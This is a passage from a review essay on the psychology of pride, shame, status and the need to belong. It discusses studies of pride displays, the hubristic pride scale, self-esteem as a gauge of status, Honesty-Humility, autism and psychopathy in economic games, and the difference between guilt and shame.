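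When the researchers asked directly, participants did not associate the pride display with high status. The researchers showed 103 villagers and 103 students photographs of a man posing pride, shame, happiness and a neutral expression, and asked how much respect and status someone with each expression would have. Both groups rated happiness highest and shame lowest, and rated pride no higher than neutral. Another 56 students, who saw a different man, rated pride somewhat above neutral but still below happiness.

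The researchers also used a test of automatic associations, in which people sort photographs and words as fast as they can with two buttons. If they sort faster when pride photographs share a button with words like "admired" than when they share one with words like "substandard", they probably associate pride with high status. Villagers sorted faster when pride shared a button with high-status words and shame with low-status words, and the effect was about as large in a group of 14 students. Villagers also showed the effect when a neutral expression replaced shame. When happiness replaced shame, 57 villagers showed no significant difference in speed between the pairings, whereas earlier studies had found that North Americans associate high status more strongly with pride than with happiness.

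Tracy and colleagues explain the gap between the two kinds of test by saying that people disapprove of unexplained boasting and correct for it when they have time to think. They had predicted this for Fiji, but had no clear prediction for North America. Another worry is that some of the words may describe the pose itself rather than status. The pride pose takes up space, and the Fijian word for "minor" also means "small", so the researchers repeated the analysis without that word and got the same results. However, they kept "low", which may also fit the pose poorly because the man's arms are raised.

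The study supports the idea that people in two very different societies associate the display with status. It shows little about which kind of status they mean, because the high-status words included both "dominant" and "admired", and Cheng and colleagues note that observers can't tell authentic from hubristic pride by the expression alone. It also covers only how observers see the display, so it doesn't show what the person giving it wants.

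### What the hubristic scale measures

*Conceptual and empirical challenges to the "authentic" versus "hubristic" model of pride* (Holbrook, Piazza and Fessler, 2014) argues that the hubristic pride scale does not measure what its name suggests. Arrogant people seldom think they are arrogant, so someone who agrees that he feels pompous and snobbish is criticising himself. Across four studies, hubristic scores did not correlate with crediting one's successes to effort, ability, lasting traits or one's own actions. High scorers instead tended to blame their failures on their own shortcomings, and in one study they saw themselves as undeserving of credit for success. Authentic pride went with crediting both effort and ability, although the theory ties it to effort alone.

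The scale may therefore identify people who admit to showing more pride than they have earned. That could explain part of the scale's link with dominance, since people willing to call themselves conceited may be equally willing to say that they enjoy controlling others. It would not explain why the athletes' teammates, who did not know their answers, rated high scorers as more dominant.

Defenders of the scales replied, and Holbrook and his co-authors answered with a new study in *Further challenges to the authentic/hubristic model of pride* (2014). Authentic pride again followed from crediting a success to natural ability. In their 2023 review, Tracy and colleagues acknowledge that Holbrook's studies failed to replicate the division between effort and ability, and add that personality also affects which pride people feel. Their best defence of the hubristic scale is that, even after allowing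 for narcissism, high scorers are more aggressive and more likely to lie to get ahead when their real skills are unlikely to bring them status. So the scale seems to identify some people who pursue rank by bad means, whether or not it measures a feeling of pride.

*Pride*, a meta-analysis by Dickens and Robins (2020), combined 94 samples with about 65,000 people, most of them North American students. The two scales correlated at only 0.13. The table gives each scale's average correlations with other measures.

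| Measure | Samples | Authentic pride | Hubristic pride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another questionnaire about pride | 4 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Self-esteem | 57 | 0.63 | −0.12 |
| Narcissism | 46 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Prestige | 6 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | 9 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Own view of one's social status | 5 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Need to belong | 24 | −0.13 | −0.01 |

The links with prestige and dominance were much as Cheng and colleagues had found, but all of these measures are self-reports. The result in the first row is the most damaging to the hubristic scale, which has no relation to another measure of pride. Dickens and Robins conclude that the scale measures neither excessive pride nor an inflated view of one's abilities, and suggest that it may mix hubristic feelings with an awareness that other people condemn them. Robins helped to design the scales, and research groups led by him or Tracy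 supplied about two-thirds of the samples, so the meta-analysis is not independent of the theory. This makes its unfavourable finding about one of the scales more credible.

In *How Do Laypersons Interpret the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales*, Dickens, Murphy and Duong (2026) asked 509 native English speakers what they thought the scales measured. Their interpretations of the hubristic scale varied so widely that the researchers doubt it can validly measure pride or any other specific thing. This undermines the case for a separate pride of superiority that goes with dominance, though such a feeling may well exist and need a better questionnaire to measure it.

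The link between authentic pride and prestige is better supported, but part of it may come from self-esteem, which correlates at 0.63 with authentic pride in the meta-analysis and at 0.45 with prestige among Cheng's undergraduates. If self-esteem were the only connection, authentic pride and prestige would correlate at 0.63 × 0.45, or 0.28. They actually correlate at 0.50, so something else must connect them too. The calculation is rough, because the numbers come from different samples and Cheng's self-esteem figure controls for narcissism.

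### Pride in improving and pride in beating others

Dividing pride by what people measure themselves against would be more useful for deciding whether pride needs a status drive. Mastery pride comes from doing better than before or meeting a standard, and comparative pride comes from doing better than other people. A runner who finishes 9,000th in a marathon but beats her own best time can feel mastery pride without comparative pride.

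The authentic scale can't separate them, because both she and the winner would say they felt accomplished and successful. The hubristic scale can't measure comparative pride either, because the winner may be delighted to have beaten everyone without feeling snobbish.

The two kinds of pride are also hard to tell apart in a single life. Tracy and colleagues illustrate their theory with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who as a teenager trained for miles after school because he felt that he had become something on his bike. They suggest that by the time he took drugs to win races, he had stopped caring about who he could become and started caring about how others saw him. Cheating would gain nothing for a man who only wanted to ride as well as he could, so the later Armstrong looks like someone who wanted admiration or victory. But at 16 he was already earning $20,000 a year in prize money, which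 rewards beating other riders. His early pride may also have depended on comparing himself with others, at a time when honest training was enough to satisfy it.

Some results suggest that authentic pride depends little on an audience. It correlates at 0.37 with intrinsic motivation, which is doing something for its own sake, and at only 0.05 with motivation by outside rewards. People high in authentic pride report a slightly weaker need to belong and less fear of being judged badly, though only two samples measured the fear. These results don't prove that such people are indifferent to approval, because they may want it less when they already have plenty of it.

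According to Tracy and colleagues, children first feel proud when their parents praise them for things their society values, and later when teachers and peers do. Eventually they feel proud of the same things when nobody comments. If that is right, the woman who posted the wallet anonymously learned her standard from other people, so her pride had a social origin even though she felt it alone. She may also have learned it from people she admired, in which case their prestige influenced what she is proud of.

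However, pride can have a social origin without coming from rank. A daughter only needs to be sensitive to approval to learn from her father's praise, and she could admire his honesty and adopt it without wanting to be admired for it. Her pride might still depend on his approval when she is an adult, if she feels proud by imagining his reaction, as Byrnes's Approval Reward would predict.

Rank could also affect pride through the standard people judge themselves by. Running a marathon in under four hours is something to be proud of partly because many runners can't do it, and hardly anyone is proud of getting faster at counting paving stones. Suppose a runner's pride fades when she learns that most of her club improved by more than she did. This doesn't prove that she cared about rank, because she has also learned that the improvement was easier than she thought, and people are less proud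 of easy things. Even three-year-olds show signs of pride after succeeding at a hard task but not after an easy one.

A fairer test would use a task whose difficulty people already know, such as a chess puzzle with an established rating. A solver who heard that other players had solved it faster would learn little more about the puzzle but a good deal about her place among them. If she still felt less proud, the most likely reason would be a concern for rank.

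## Surveys and experiments separating the wish to belong from the wish for status

The chess player who feels less proud after others beat her time may worry less about her rank than about the others losing interest in her and no longer inviting her. If fear of rejection explained most of what looks like concern for status, people might need only a wish for acceptance to feel pride and shame and follow norms. Psychologists have tried to separate the two wishes with surveys and with experiments that give people made-up information about how others will see them.

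### The case for each motive

In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) argued that people have an innate need for at least a few lasting relationships. Meeting this need takes frequent, pleasant contact with the same few people, who must also care about one's welfare over time. Neither friendly talk with a different stranger every day nor a devoted brother one never sees would be enough. Natural selection would have favoured people who wanted such bonds, because the bonds would have brought them shared food, mates, help with their children and allies against rival groups.

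Baumeister and Leary set nine criteria for calling a motive fundamental. Among other things, it should not derive from another motive, and people who can't satisfy it should suffer in health or adjustment, not just in mood. People should also be able to get enough of what they seek. Someone with several close friends should have little interest in finding more, and someone who loses a friend should in time be as content with a new one. Baumeister and Leary reviewed evidence that people form bonds easily, resist ending them and fare worse without them, which is consistent with a need to belong. They also suggested that several other motives serve this need. People may want approval, for example, because nobody can form or keep a relationship without it.

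Twenty years later, Anderson and colleagues used similar criteria to argue that the desire for status is also fundamental. By these criteria, status must affect people's lasting well-being and health, and people must pursue it in many different ways. The desire must be more than a by-product of another motive, and it must appear in people of every culture, age and personality, though some may want status much less than others.

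One study followed business students into the workforce and found that their happiness rose if they felt more respected in their new surroundings and fell if they felt less respected. In another, researchers exposed 106 people to a cold virus, and those who had placed themselves low on a ladder of standing in their community were more likely to develop an infection. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for health habits, but low mood could explain it by both making people rate themselves lower and weakening their resistance.

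The evidence that people pursue status is broad. They give more generously when others are watching, overrate themselves on the skills that their group prizes, and avoid asking for help. When researchers let people choose their rank in a laboratory team, 88% wanted first or second place. People chose a lower rank when they thought the group expected it of them, so some of those who chose lower ranks may still have wanted status.

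### Respect with liking held constant

People might want status only because it makes others like them. *The pursuit of status* (Leary, Jongman-Sereno and Diebels, 2014) distinguishes being liked from having status. People accept someone because they value their relationship with him (relational value), and they grant him status because he seems useful for reaching shared goals (instrumental social value). For example, villagers may grant their only doctor status because they need his skills, without wanting him as a friend.

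Anderson and colleagues also define status this way, but they reject the idea, which they attribute to Leary's group, that the desire for status is a by-product of the need to belong. Another possibility is that people want to be valued, and that being liked and being respected are both ways of being valued. Evidence against the by-product idea does not necessarily count against this one.

The main evidence against the by-product theory comes from studies that measure both respect and liking. Fournier asked students in grades 7 to 11 to rate one another. Those rated high in respect, prominence and influence had higher self-esteem and less depression than equally well-liked students who were rated lower. Huo and colleagues got a similar result for self-esteem among 1,377 students at two American high schools. Tay and Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that those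 who felt respected tended to be happier, however well their need to belong was met.

In a 2001 experiment, Leary, Cottrell and Phillips told people how many members of their group had supposedly nominated them as leader, and how many wanted them in the group. Both kinds of news affected self-esteem. But a leader is necessarily a member, so being nominated as leader also implied being accepted.

Anderson and colleagues also point to people who pursue status at the expense of being liked. In one study, people who were trying to be liked did not boast about their abilities, and those who did boast were not liked any better. People also avoid asking for help, although asking can make others like them more. Someone who wanted respect only in order to be liked would do better to ask. This evidence is useful, but people often misjudge what makes others like them, and someone who simply wanted to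 be valued might also give up a little liking for a lot of respect.

### Self-esteem as a gauge

Sociometer theory, which Leary and his collaborators proposed in 1995, treats self-esteem as a gauge of social acceptance. A fall in self-esteem signals to people that others may be about to exclude them, and prompts them to repair those relationships. A later version extends the theory from acceptance to relational value in general.

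Nikhila Mahadevan, Aiden Gregg and Constantine Sedikides propose that self-esteem is also a "hierometer", a gauge of status. Competing for status is risky, and people whom others already respect are more likely to win. According to the theory, gaining status raises self-esteem, which makes people more assertive, and losing status lowers it, which makes them give way.

Hierometer theory predicts that people with little status will compete for it less, whereas hunger gets stronger the longer someone goes without food. So under this theory, a meek person at the bottom of a group might still have a normal status drive.

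Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, tested both theories with two surveys and two experiments. In the first survey, they asked 940 people from more than 60 countries how much they felt that others respected and admired them (status) and liked and accepted them (inclusion). They also measured self-esteem and narcissism, meaning a grandiose view of oneself rather than a clinical disorder. The second survey, of 627 Americans, used the same status and inclusion questions but different questionnaires for self-esteem and narcissism. The table shows how strongly self-esteem and narcissism each correlated with status when inclusion was held constant, and with inclusion when status was held constant.

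| | Status | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem, first survey | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Self-esteem, second survey | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Narcissism, first survey | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Narcissism, second survey | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The self-esteem results look like proof that respect and acceptance matter separately, but a single underlying cause could produce them. Suppose that self-esteem depends only on how much others value a person, and correlates with that at 0.7. Suppose also that the status and inclusion questionnaires are both imperfect measures of being valued, each correlating with it at 0.8. Each questionnaire will then correlate with self-esteem at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and with the other questionnaire at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With one questionnaire held constant, the correlation between the other and self-esteem is

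(0.56 − 0.56 × 0.64) / √((1 − 0.56²)(1 − 0.64²)) ≈ 0.32,

which is about what the first survey found. The same problem affects any study that holds liking constant using an imperfect measure of it.

Narcissism correlated positively with feeling admired, and either did not correlate with feeling liked or correlated negatively with it. This is harder to explain if both questionnaires measured only how much others value a person, because narcissism should then correlate about equally with each. But people with a grandiose view of themselves are likely to overestimate how much others admire them, so the surveys can't show that being admired makes anyone narcissistic.

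For the experiments, Mahadevan and colleagues invented a psychological test. Students answered 90 questions, some resembling an intelligence test and others about emotions, and then read a randomly assigned forecast of how much status and inclusion they would have in life. Each forecast placed the student at about the 90th or the 35th percentile of young adults for status, and separately for inclusion. Students with a high-status forecast read that people would respect them and value their opinions, while those with a high-inclusion forecast read that people would enjoy their company. The status forecasts changed how much status students expected but had no significant effect on how much inclusion they expected, and the inclusion forecasts did the reverse, which is a clear improvement on the leadership experiment.

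In the first experiment, with 104 students, self-esteem averaged 5.35 on a seven-point scale after a high-status forecast and 4.54 after a low-status one. For inclusion the averages were 5.22 and 4.61, a difference that was only just significant. The effects were larger in the second experiment, which had 259 students and used an eight-point scale. The averages there were 5.87 and 4.16 for status, and 5.52 and 4.43 for inclusion. High-status forecasts also made students slightly more narcissistic in both experiments. High-inclusion forecasts had no significant effect on narcissism in the first experiment and reduced it a little in the second.

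The second experiment also gives some evidence against a simple version of the idea that people just want to be valued, in which respect and liking are interchangeable. If they were, a forecast that others would like them should have raised students' self-esteem most when they expected little respect. Instead, it raised self-esteem by 1.93 points among students with a high-status forecast and by only 0.43 points, which was not significant, among the others. The first experiment found no such pattern.

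The status forecast may have worked because it led students to think they were clever. A student who had just answered questions like those in an intelligence test, and then read that people would think highly of her abilities, might have felt better about herself even if she didn't care about other people's respect. Both forecasts also came as percentiles, so students who learned that people would like them also learned that they would be better liked than most. The experiments therefore separate respect from liking, but they don't separate either from comparison with others.

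They also measured how students felt about themselves, not what they wanted. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2020), a study that followed people over several days, comes closer to measuring motivation. Its results suggest that self-esteem rises and falls with both status and inclusion, and affects how assertive people are and how much they seek others' company. Narcissism seems to rise and fall mainly with status and to affect assertiveness.

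The best evidence on motivation may be what happens to a desire once it is satisfied. Baumeister and Leary expect the need to belong to fade once people have enough close relationships. According to Anderson and colleagues, having status seems to make people want it more. In a negotiation experiment they cite, people who had learned that their industry held them in high esteem cared more than others about getting respect from their opponent. If both claims are right, the two motives differ in how they work as well as in what they aim at. But the participants may just have been acting out the role of an eminent person.

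Shame seems to respond to status as well. *How Does Social Status Relate to Self-Esteem and Emotion?* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2022) reports six studies with 1,719 participants. Those with higher status felt less shame. Raising people's status experimentally reduced their shame, partly by raising their self-esteem, but did not affect their guilt. These experiments varied status and self-esteem but not acceptance, so they don't show that shame responds to status in particular. In Robertson and colleagues' token game, players felt shame when the others no longer wanted to work with them.

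### Foragers and would-be leaders

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that there is less evidence that the desire for status is universal. Apart from the 123-country survey, most of it comes from industrial societies. They do cite research on small-scale societies, where people seek status by being generous or by becoming good hunters or healers. Among the Tsimane', an Amazonian people, men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on visible luxuries such as watches and radios.

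The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foraging bands without chiefs stay equal because their members act together against anyone who tries to dominate them, at first with ridicule or disobedience and, in extreme cases, with expulsion or killing. On this account, people can live without leaders even if they all want to lead, but equality takes constant effort, which would be unnecessary if nobody ever tried to take charge.

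This shows that some people have the motive, but not that everyone does. One ambitious man in each generation could be enough to keep a band on its guard, and the other members might hate taking orders without wanting to give them. The argument also mainly concerns dominance, which Anderson and colleagues left out of their review. A band that mocks a bully may still admire its best hunter, so its members could want respect as much as anyone else does.

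The claim that there is a universal status drive becomes impossible to test if open competition for rank counts as evidence for the drive and its absence counts as evidence that people are suppressing it. Boehm's account avoids this problem only where observers have seen people try to take charge and others stop them. A society with neither ambitious people nor customs for restraining them would count against it.

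The theory that people follow norms to gain rank does not easily explain norm-following in such a band, because one of the band's main norms is that nobody should rise above the others. People who follow that norm give up a chance of rank. They might still follow it to win respect, since neighbours may think well of a modest man, or to avoid a quarrel.

### Whether approval counts as status

In the first survey by Mahadevan and colleagues, a factor analysis grouped three statements separately from both status and inclusion: that others "approve of how I live my life", "think well of how I conduct myself" and "approve of my behavior". The first two came from the status questionnaire and the third from the inclusion questionnaire. The researchers dropped all three because they concerned approval. The statements may have grouped together merely because they were worded similarly. Even so, approval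 of conduct is the kind of good opinion that has most to do with following norms, and the later comparisons between status and inclusion leave it out.

Baumeister and Leary assign the wish for approval to the need to belong, but other researchers have counted it as status. Huo and colleagues wrote the first two statements to measure how far students felt respected, and Anderson and colleagues treat the results as evidence about status. The same wish can therefore support either theory, depending on how researchers classify it. Tay and Diener measured respect by asking people whether others treated them with respect and whether they were proud of something. Because pride was part of the measure, their survey is a poor guide to whether pride depends on status. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) also complain that researchers have defined and measured status in many ways, with inconsistent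 results for self-esteem.

In their 2022 paper, Mahadevan and colleagues define status as being respected and admired, but they also call its pursuit a zero-sum game, in which one person can rise only if another falls. This makes the definition harder to apply, because rank is zero-sum but respect is not. A society could treat everybody with respect, and being treated with respect is part of what the 123-country survey measured.

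Under the broad definition, a woman who hopes her neighbours think she is honest already wants status. Pride and shame could hardly exist without that desire, except perhaps in people who judge themselves entirely by their own standards. Under the narrow definition, she could care a great deal about her neighbours' opinion without wanting to rank above any of them. Most of the evidence that status matters independently of belonging concerns respect rather than rank, so it gives little reason to doubt that such a person could exist.

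## Prosocial behaviour in people with weak status motives or weak concern for reputation

If norm-following depends on wanting status, people who want little of it should cheat more and share less than others, at least when nobody can punish them. Personality questionnaires can help identify such people. Researchers have also studied autistic people, whose generosity may depend less on who is watching, and people with psychopathic traits, some of whom want to dominate others but feel little guilt. These studies compare people who already differ, so they can show which traits occur together but not whether one causes another.

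### Honest people with little interest in status

Honesty-Humility is one of six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, divide it into four facets: sincerity (not flattering others or pretending to like them to get favours), fairness (not cheating or stealing for gain), greed avoidance (having little interest in wealth, luxury goods or signs of high social status) and modesty (seeing oneself as ordinary and claiming no special treatment). Someone who scores high on the whole trait therefore reports both behaving honestly and caring little about status, which is surprising under the status theory.

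*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of how 51 traits relate to behaviour in economic games, where players' choices decide how much they and others receive. Honesty-Humility correlated at 0.20 with generous or cooperative choices, across 80 samples and 16,903 people. Only guilt-proneness (0.22) and social value orientation (0.26) had stronger correlations, and researchers measure social value orientation with choices much like those in the games.

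The games differ in what a selfish player risks. In a dictator game, one player decides how to split some money with another, who must accept the split. In an ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the recipient decides how much to return. In a social dilemma, such as paying into a fund that grows and then benefits everyone equally, the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each member does better by holding back.

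| Player's choice | Samples | Correlation with Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|
| How much to give in a dictator game | 43 | 0.26 |
| How much to return in a trust game | 7 | 0.22 |
| Whether to cooperate in a social dilemma | 27 | 0.18 |
| How much to send in a trust game | 12 | 0.11 |
| How much to offer in an ultimatum game | 16 | 0.09 |
| Whether to accept an ultimatum offer | 15 | 0.02 |

The dictator and the player making an ultimatum offer face the same decision, but only the dictator can be selfish without risking rejection. Honesty-Humility correlates nearly three times as strongly with dictators' giving as with ultimatum offers, probably because the threat of rejection gives people low in the trait a selfish reason to be fair. Even for dictators, the effect is modest. If both the trait and giving followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that about 58% of people above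 average in Honesty-Humility gave more than average, compared with 42% of people below average.

People who score high in Honesty-Humility seem to share more because they will not profit at someone else's expense. They might also share more because they do not want the money, since greed avoidance covers indifference to wealth as well as to status, but one result counts against this. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Honesty-Humility correlated at 0.30 with how much 340 people gave in a dictator game, but at −0.03 with how much a group of 170 spent to punish a player who had shared too little with someone else. People who merely didn't care about money would probably have spent more on punishment too, unless they also disliked punishing. In *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic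 Games*, high scorers were no more generous than low scorers when they could raise a partner's payment at no cost to themselves.

### Which part of the trait does the work

Lee and Ashton made low interest in status, power and luxury part of Honesty-Humility, so correlating the trait with a questionnaire about wanting these things would reveal little. Researchers need to know how each of its four facets relates to behaviour, but none of the facets is among the 51 traits in the meta-analysis. The same result for the total score could arise from very different relationships between the facets and behaviour.

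If the four facets count equally and correlate at 0.3 with one another, the overall correlation of 0.20 could come from each facet correlating with sharing at about 0.14. It could also come from sincerity and fairness correlating with sharing at 0.28 and the other two not at all, in which case interest in status would make no difference. A third possibility is that sincerity and fairness correlate with sharing at 0.35 and the other two at −0.07. Only this case would fit the status theory, because people with less interest in status would share slightly less.

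The closest results in the meta-analysis make the last case unlikely. Greed correlated at −0.16 with prosocial behaviour, competitiveness at −0.12 and power at −0.09, so people with stronger interests in these tended to share and cooperate less. But a person can want respect without being greedy or competitive, and may be generous to earn it. Researchers could easily test greed avoidance separately. Heckman (2022) reports reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.83 for it in two samples, against averages of 0.70 and 0.73 for all the facets, so its questions measure it more consistently than average.

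People with low interest in status may also still have some. Hochschule Bochum's *Your HEXACO-PI-R Results*, a sample results sheet, gives norms for greed avoidance, on which the highest score is 5. Half of people score 2.63 or less, and nine in ten score 4.00 or less. Someone at the 90th percentile is therefore one point below the strongest denial of interest in status that the questionnaire allows, and norm-following may need only a little of that interest.

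Honesty-Humility may correlate with sharing because people who want approval describe themselves as honest and modest, and also share generously when experimenters can see their choices. In the meta-analysis, 95.9% of the results relied on people's descriptions of themselves. But self-presentation, the deliberate management of one's image, correlated with prosocial behaviour at only 0.05 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15). Even at the top of that range, self-presentation alone could not produce a correlation above 0.15 between Honesty-Humility and sharing. Honesty-Humility also predicted behaviour about as well with real money as with imaginary money, although giving away imaginary money is a much cheaper way to look good.

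This evidence makes it unlikely that the wish to impress explains most of the correlation. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Thielmann and colleagues group self-presentation with self-control, so their measures may capture skill at managing one's image more than a wish for approval. People may also behave well in private to keep a good opinion of themselves, as *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* points out. That motive needs no audience, though it might have originated in other people's approval.

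### Giving in front of an observer

People generally give more when others are watching, so researchers have asked whether autistic people do too. If autistic people give as much as others but do not give more when watched, their generosity can hardly depend on wanting to look good.

In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2011), autistic and non-autistic people made real donations to charity, sometimes with an observer present. According to *Peer pressure*, a news report on the study in The Transmitter, ten autistic people and eleven others each received $45 and answered 50 requests to give some of it to UNICEF. The amounts varied, so one request might cost the giver $4 and give UNICEF $16, while another cost $16 and gave UNICEF $4. Participants knew that only one of their answers, drawn at random, would count. In one part of the experiment, the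 researchers claimed that a computer error meant someone had to watch and write down the choices.

The non-autistic participants accepted more requests when someone watched, and those who had given least in private changed the most. The autistic participants gave slightly less than the others in private, and being watched did not make them give more. Both groups did better on a simple attention test when someone was watching, so the autistic participants did notice the observer. Caltech said in a statement that thinking about what others think of us "seems to be completely lacking in individuals with autism."

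Ten people are too few for such a strong conclusion, because a conventional test would miss a half-standard-deviation increase in donations from being watched about 70% of the time. *Reputation management* (2013) repeated the comparison with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, and again the autistic adults gave no more to charity when watched. But the researchers told half the participants that the observer would receive their gifts and could then give something back. Among these participants, both autistic and non-autistic adults gave more when watched, though the increase was smaller for autistic adults.

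Autistic adults can take account of what an observer will think. They may do it when there is something to gain, while non-autistic adults do it even for an observer who can give them nothing. If this difference is real, reputation is more of a learned goal for autistic adults, who value it for what it brings. However, only about ten autistic people were in the condition where the observer could give something in return, and they may have been thinking of that return rather than their reputation.

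Studies of children also disagree. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012), children rated some pictures and then rated one again in front of an experimenter who said she had drawn it. Only the non-autistic children raised their ratings. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* (Cage, Bird and Pellicano, 2016) compared 33 autistic and 33 non-autistic children aged 7 to 14 in a sharing game. Neither group shared more when another child watched and wrote down their choices, so the game could not reveal a difference between them.

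In Cage and colleagues' other task, children played computer games, saw themselves ranked first or eighth out of ten on a leader board, and chose whether to save the result for other players to see. The experimenters had fixed the ranks in advance. Autistic and non-autistic children did not differ in these choices. Autistic children may therefore care as much as others about how their rank looks, even if they do not flatter anyone or give more to impress an onlooker. Social interest also varies among autistic people, and Cage and colleagues note that some autistic children want many friends while others prefer to be alone.

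*Audience effects*, a review, suggests that autistic people might react less to being watched either because they find it hard to work out what an observer thinks or because they understand it but care less. It also reports that about 30% of autistic people have social anxiety disorder, which makes people react more strongly to an audience, especially a critical one. Someone who dreads other people's contempt but cannot tell how to prevent it might behave in Izuma's experiment just like someone who feels no dread, but only the second person's behaviour would be evidence about weak motives.

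### Generosity and moral judgement in autism

Evidence conflicts on whether autistic people are as generous as others. In *Reduced social preferences in autism*, autistic participants gave abnormally little to charities that help people, compared with charities for animals, the environment or mental health. Pictures and descriptions of the people in need affected them less than the control group. Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, found that autistic adults shared as much as others with people they felt close to and more with people they did not feel close to. This replicated earlier results, and repetitive answering did not explain it. Forbes and colleagues suggest that some autistic people think differently about fairness.

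Sharing equally with friends and strangers may be a stricter form of fairness than most people practise. If the same people also gave no more when watched, their equal sharing would be a good example of norm-following with little concern for reputation. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, suggest that people might also come to follow norms through reasoning. Autistic adults judged imaginary dilemmas about harming one person to help others much as non-autistic adults did, but relied on non-verbal reasoning to keep strictly to rules against harm. The study measured only their judgements, and people do not always obey the rules they judge by.

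Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that often makes people unusually sociable. In *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness*, people with the syndrome gave more than a comparison group overall, but no more in the basic dictator game, which both groups played before seeing someone else act generously or selfishly. Strong interest in other people therefore does not seem to be enough to make someone share more.

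### Psychopathic traits

Psychopathy seems like the opposite case because people associate it with ambition and a lack of remorse. *The dark side of mental toughness* describes a model that divides it into boldness (social dominance, resilience and adventurousness), meanness (pursuing resources aggressively without regard for others) and disinhibition (poor impulse control). These parts can vary separately, so two people with similar overall scores may have very different traits.

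Within psychopathy, dominance-seeking belongs mainly to boldness, which one common questionnaire measures with a scale called Fearless Dominance. *Social dominance and multiple dimensions of psychopathology* reports that scores on this scale correlate with how much people say they want to dominate. Most people give way when someone acts dominantly towards them. In one study, people with psychopathy instead became more dominant when an interviewer was dominant, but not when the interviewer was submissive. This effect depended on Fearless Dominance and not on other aspects of psychopathy. But many psychopathic people show no unusual desire for dominance, and boldness correlates only weakly with the other parts of psychopathy.

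In *Psychopathy and Pride*, psychopathy scales correlated negatively with guilt-proneness (−0.16 to −0.56), and the correlations were weaker for Fearless Dominance than for Coldheartedness and Self-centered Impulsivity. The results for shame depended on the measure. Impulsive people were less inclined to think badly of themselves after doing wrong, but more inclined to withdraw and hide.

Psychopathic traits predict selfishness much as low Honesty-Humility does. In the meta-analysis, psychopathy correlated at −0.19 with giving in dictator games but at only −0.05 (not significant) with offers in ultimatum games. People with psychopathic traits seem able to follow the norm of fair division when breaking it might cost them money. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, compared 288 adults in the top 5%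 for psychopathy with 427 others. The highly psychopathic adults' concern for other people's welfare fell more steeply with social distance. Forbes and colleagues found roughly the reverse in autistic adults, who were more generous than other adults to people they did not feel close to.

### Whether the patterns form a double dissociation

Status-seeking would be neither necessary nor sufficient for guilt, shame and norm-following if one group wanted little status but had all three to a normal degree, while another wanted status intensely but had little guilt or shame and broke norms freely. Autistic people and people with psychopathic traits, respectively, seem to fit these descriptions, but the studies of autism measured how people react to an observer, and the studies of psychopathy measured how much they want to dominate, so neither shows how much participants wanted respect. The groups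 also differ from most people in many other ways that affect generosity, such as anxiety and impulse control. Studying patients who lose one motive through brain damage would avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare them with how they were before.

Dominance also differs from prestige. In *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence*, teenagers who wanted to lead through dominance were more egocentric, while those who wanted prestige reported more concern for others (a correlation of 0.27). A defender of the status theory could say that people learn norms to win respect, and that someone who can get his way by frightening others doesn't need them. The theory would then predict that people who seek dominance feel little guilt. Byrnes explains sociopathy through his single-circuit proposal, without treating the two motives as separate systems.

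People who badly want admiration but feel little guilt would be harder for the status theory to explain. Grandiose narcissists come closest, since *Climbing the Dark Ladder* describes the desire for status as possibly their core motive. In the meta-analysis, narcissism correlated at −0.16 with giving in dictator games. But if the recipient and others never learn who gave what, generosity earns no admiration, so the status theory also predicts that narcissists will keep the money. It predicts that they will give much more in front of people whose respect they want. People high in Honesty-Humility, if they care little about status, should give about the same in both cases.

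## Experiments that separate guilt from shame

Even if shame disappeared along with the concern for rank, people might still follow norms out of guilt. Guilt seems less self-regarding than shame, because people can feel guilty about harm that nobody else knows of. Comparing people with different personalities is a poor test of this, but experimenters can vary whether a misdeed does harm or becomes public and measure how guilt and shame change.

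### Accounts of the difference

In the account most closely associated with the psychologist June Tangney, guilty people condemn something they did, while ashamed people condemn themselves. A driver who scratches a parked car might feel guilty and think "I did a bad thing", or feel ashamed and think "I'm a bad person". Liu, Kalokerinos and Slepian (2023), who use these phrases, add that ashamed people tend to dwell on their own distress, while guilty people tend to empathise with the person they harmed.

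Another account separates the emotions by whether anyone else knows. The driver would feel guilty on an empty street but ashamed mainly if someone saw him. Both accounts could be right, since an audience may turn his attention from the scratch to himself.

According to *Social Emotions Are Governed by a Common Grammar of Social Valuation* (Scrivner, Sznycer and colleagues, 2024), people feel guilty when they have given too little weight to the welfare of someone valuable to them, and guilt increases that weight. Suppose a woman gives her sister's welfare half as much weight as her own. She will refuse a favour that would take her 30 minutes and save her sister 40, because her sister's 40 minutes are worth only 20 of her own. If guilt raises the weight to 0.8, they are worth 32, and she will do the favour. This should happen whether or not her sister knows about the neglect. Shame concerns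 the weight her sister gives to her welfare, which will not fall unless her sister finds out.

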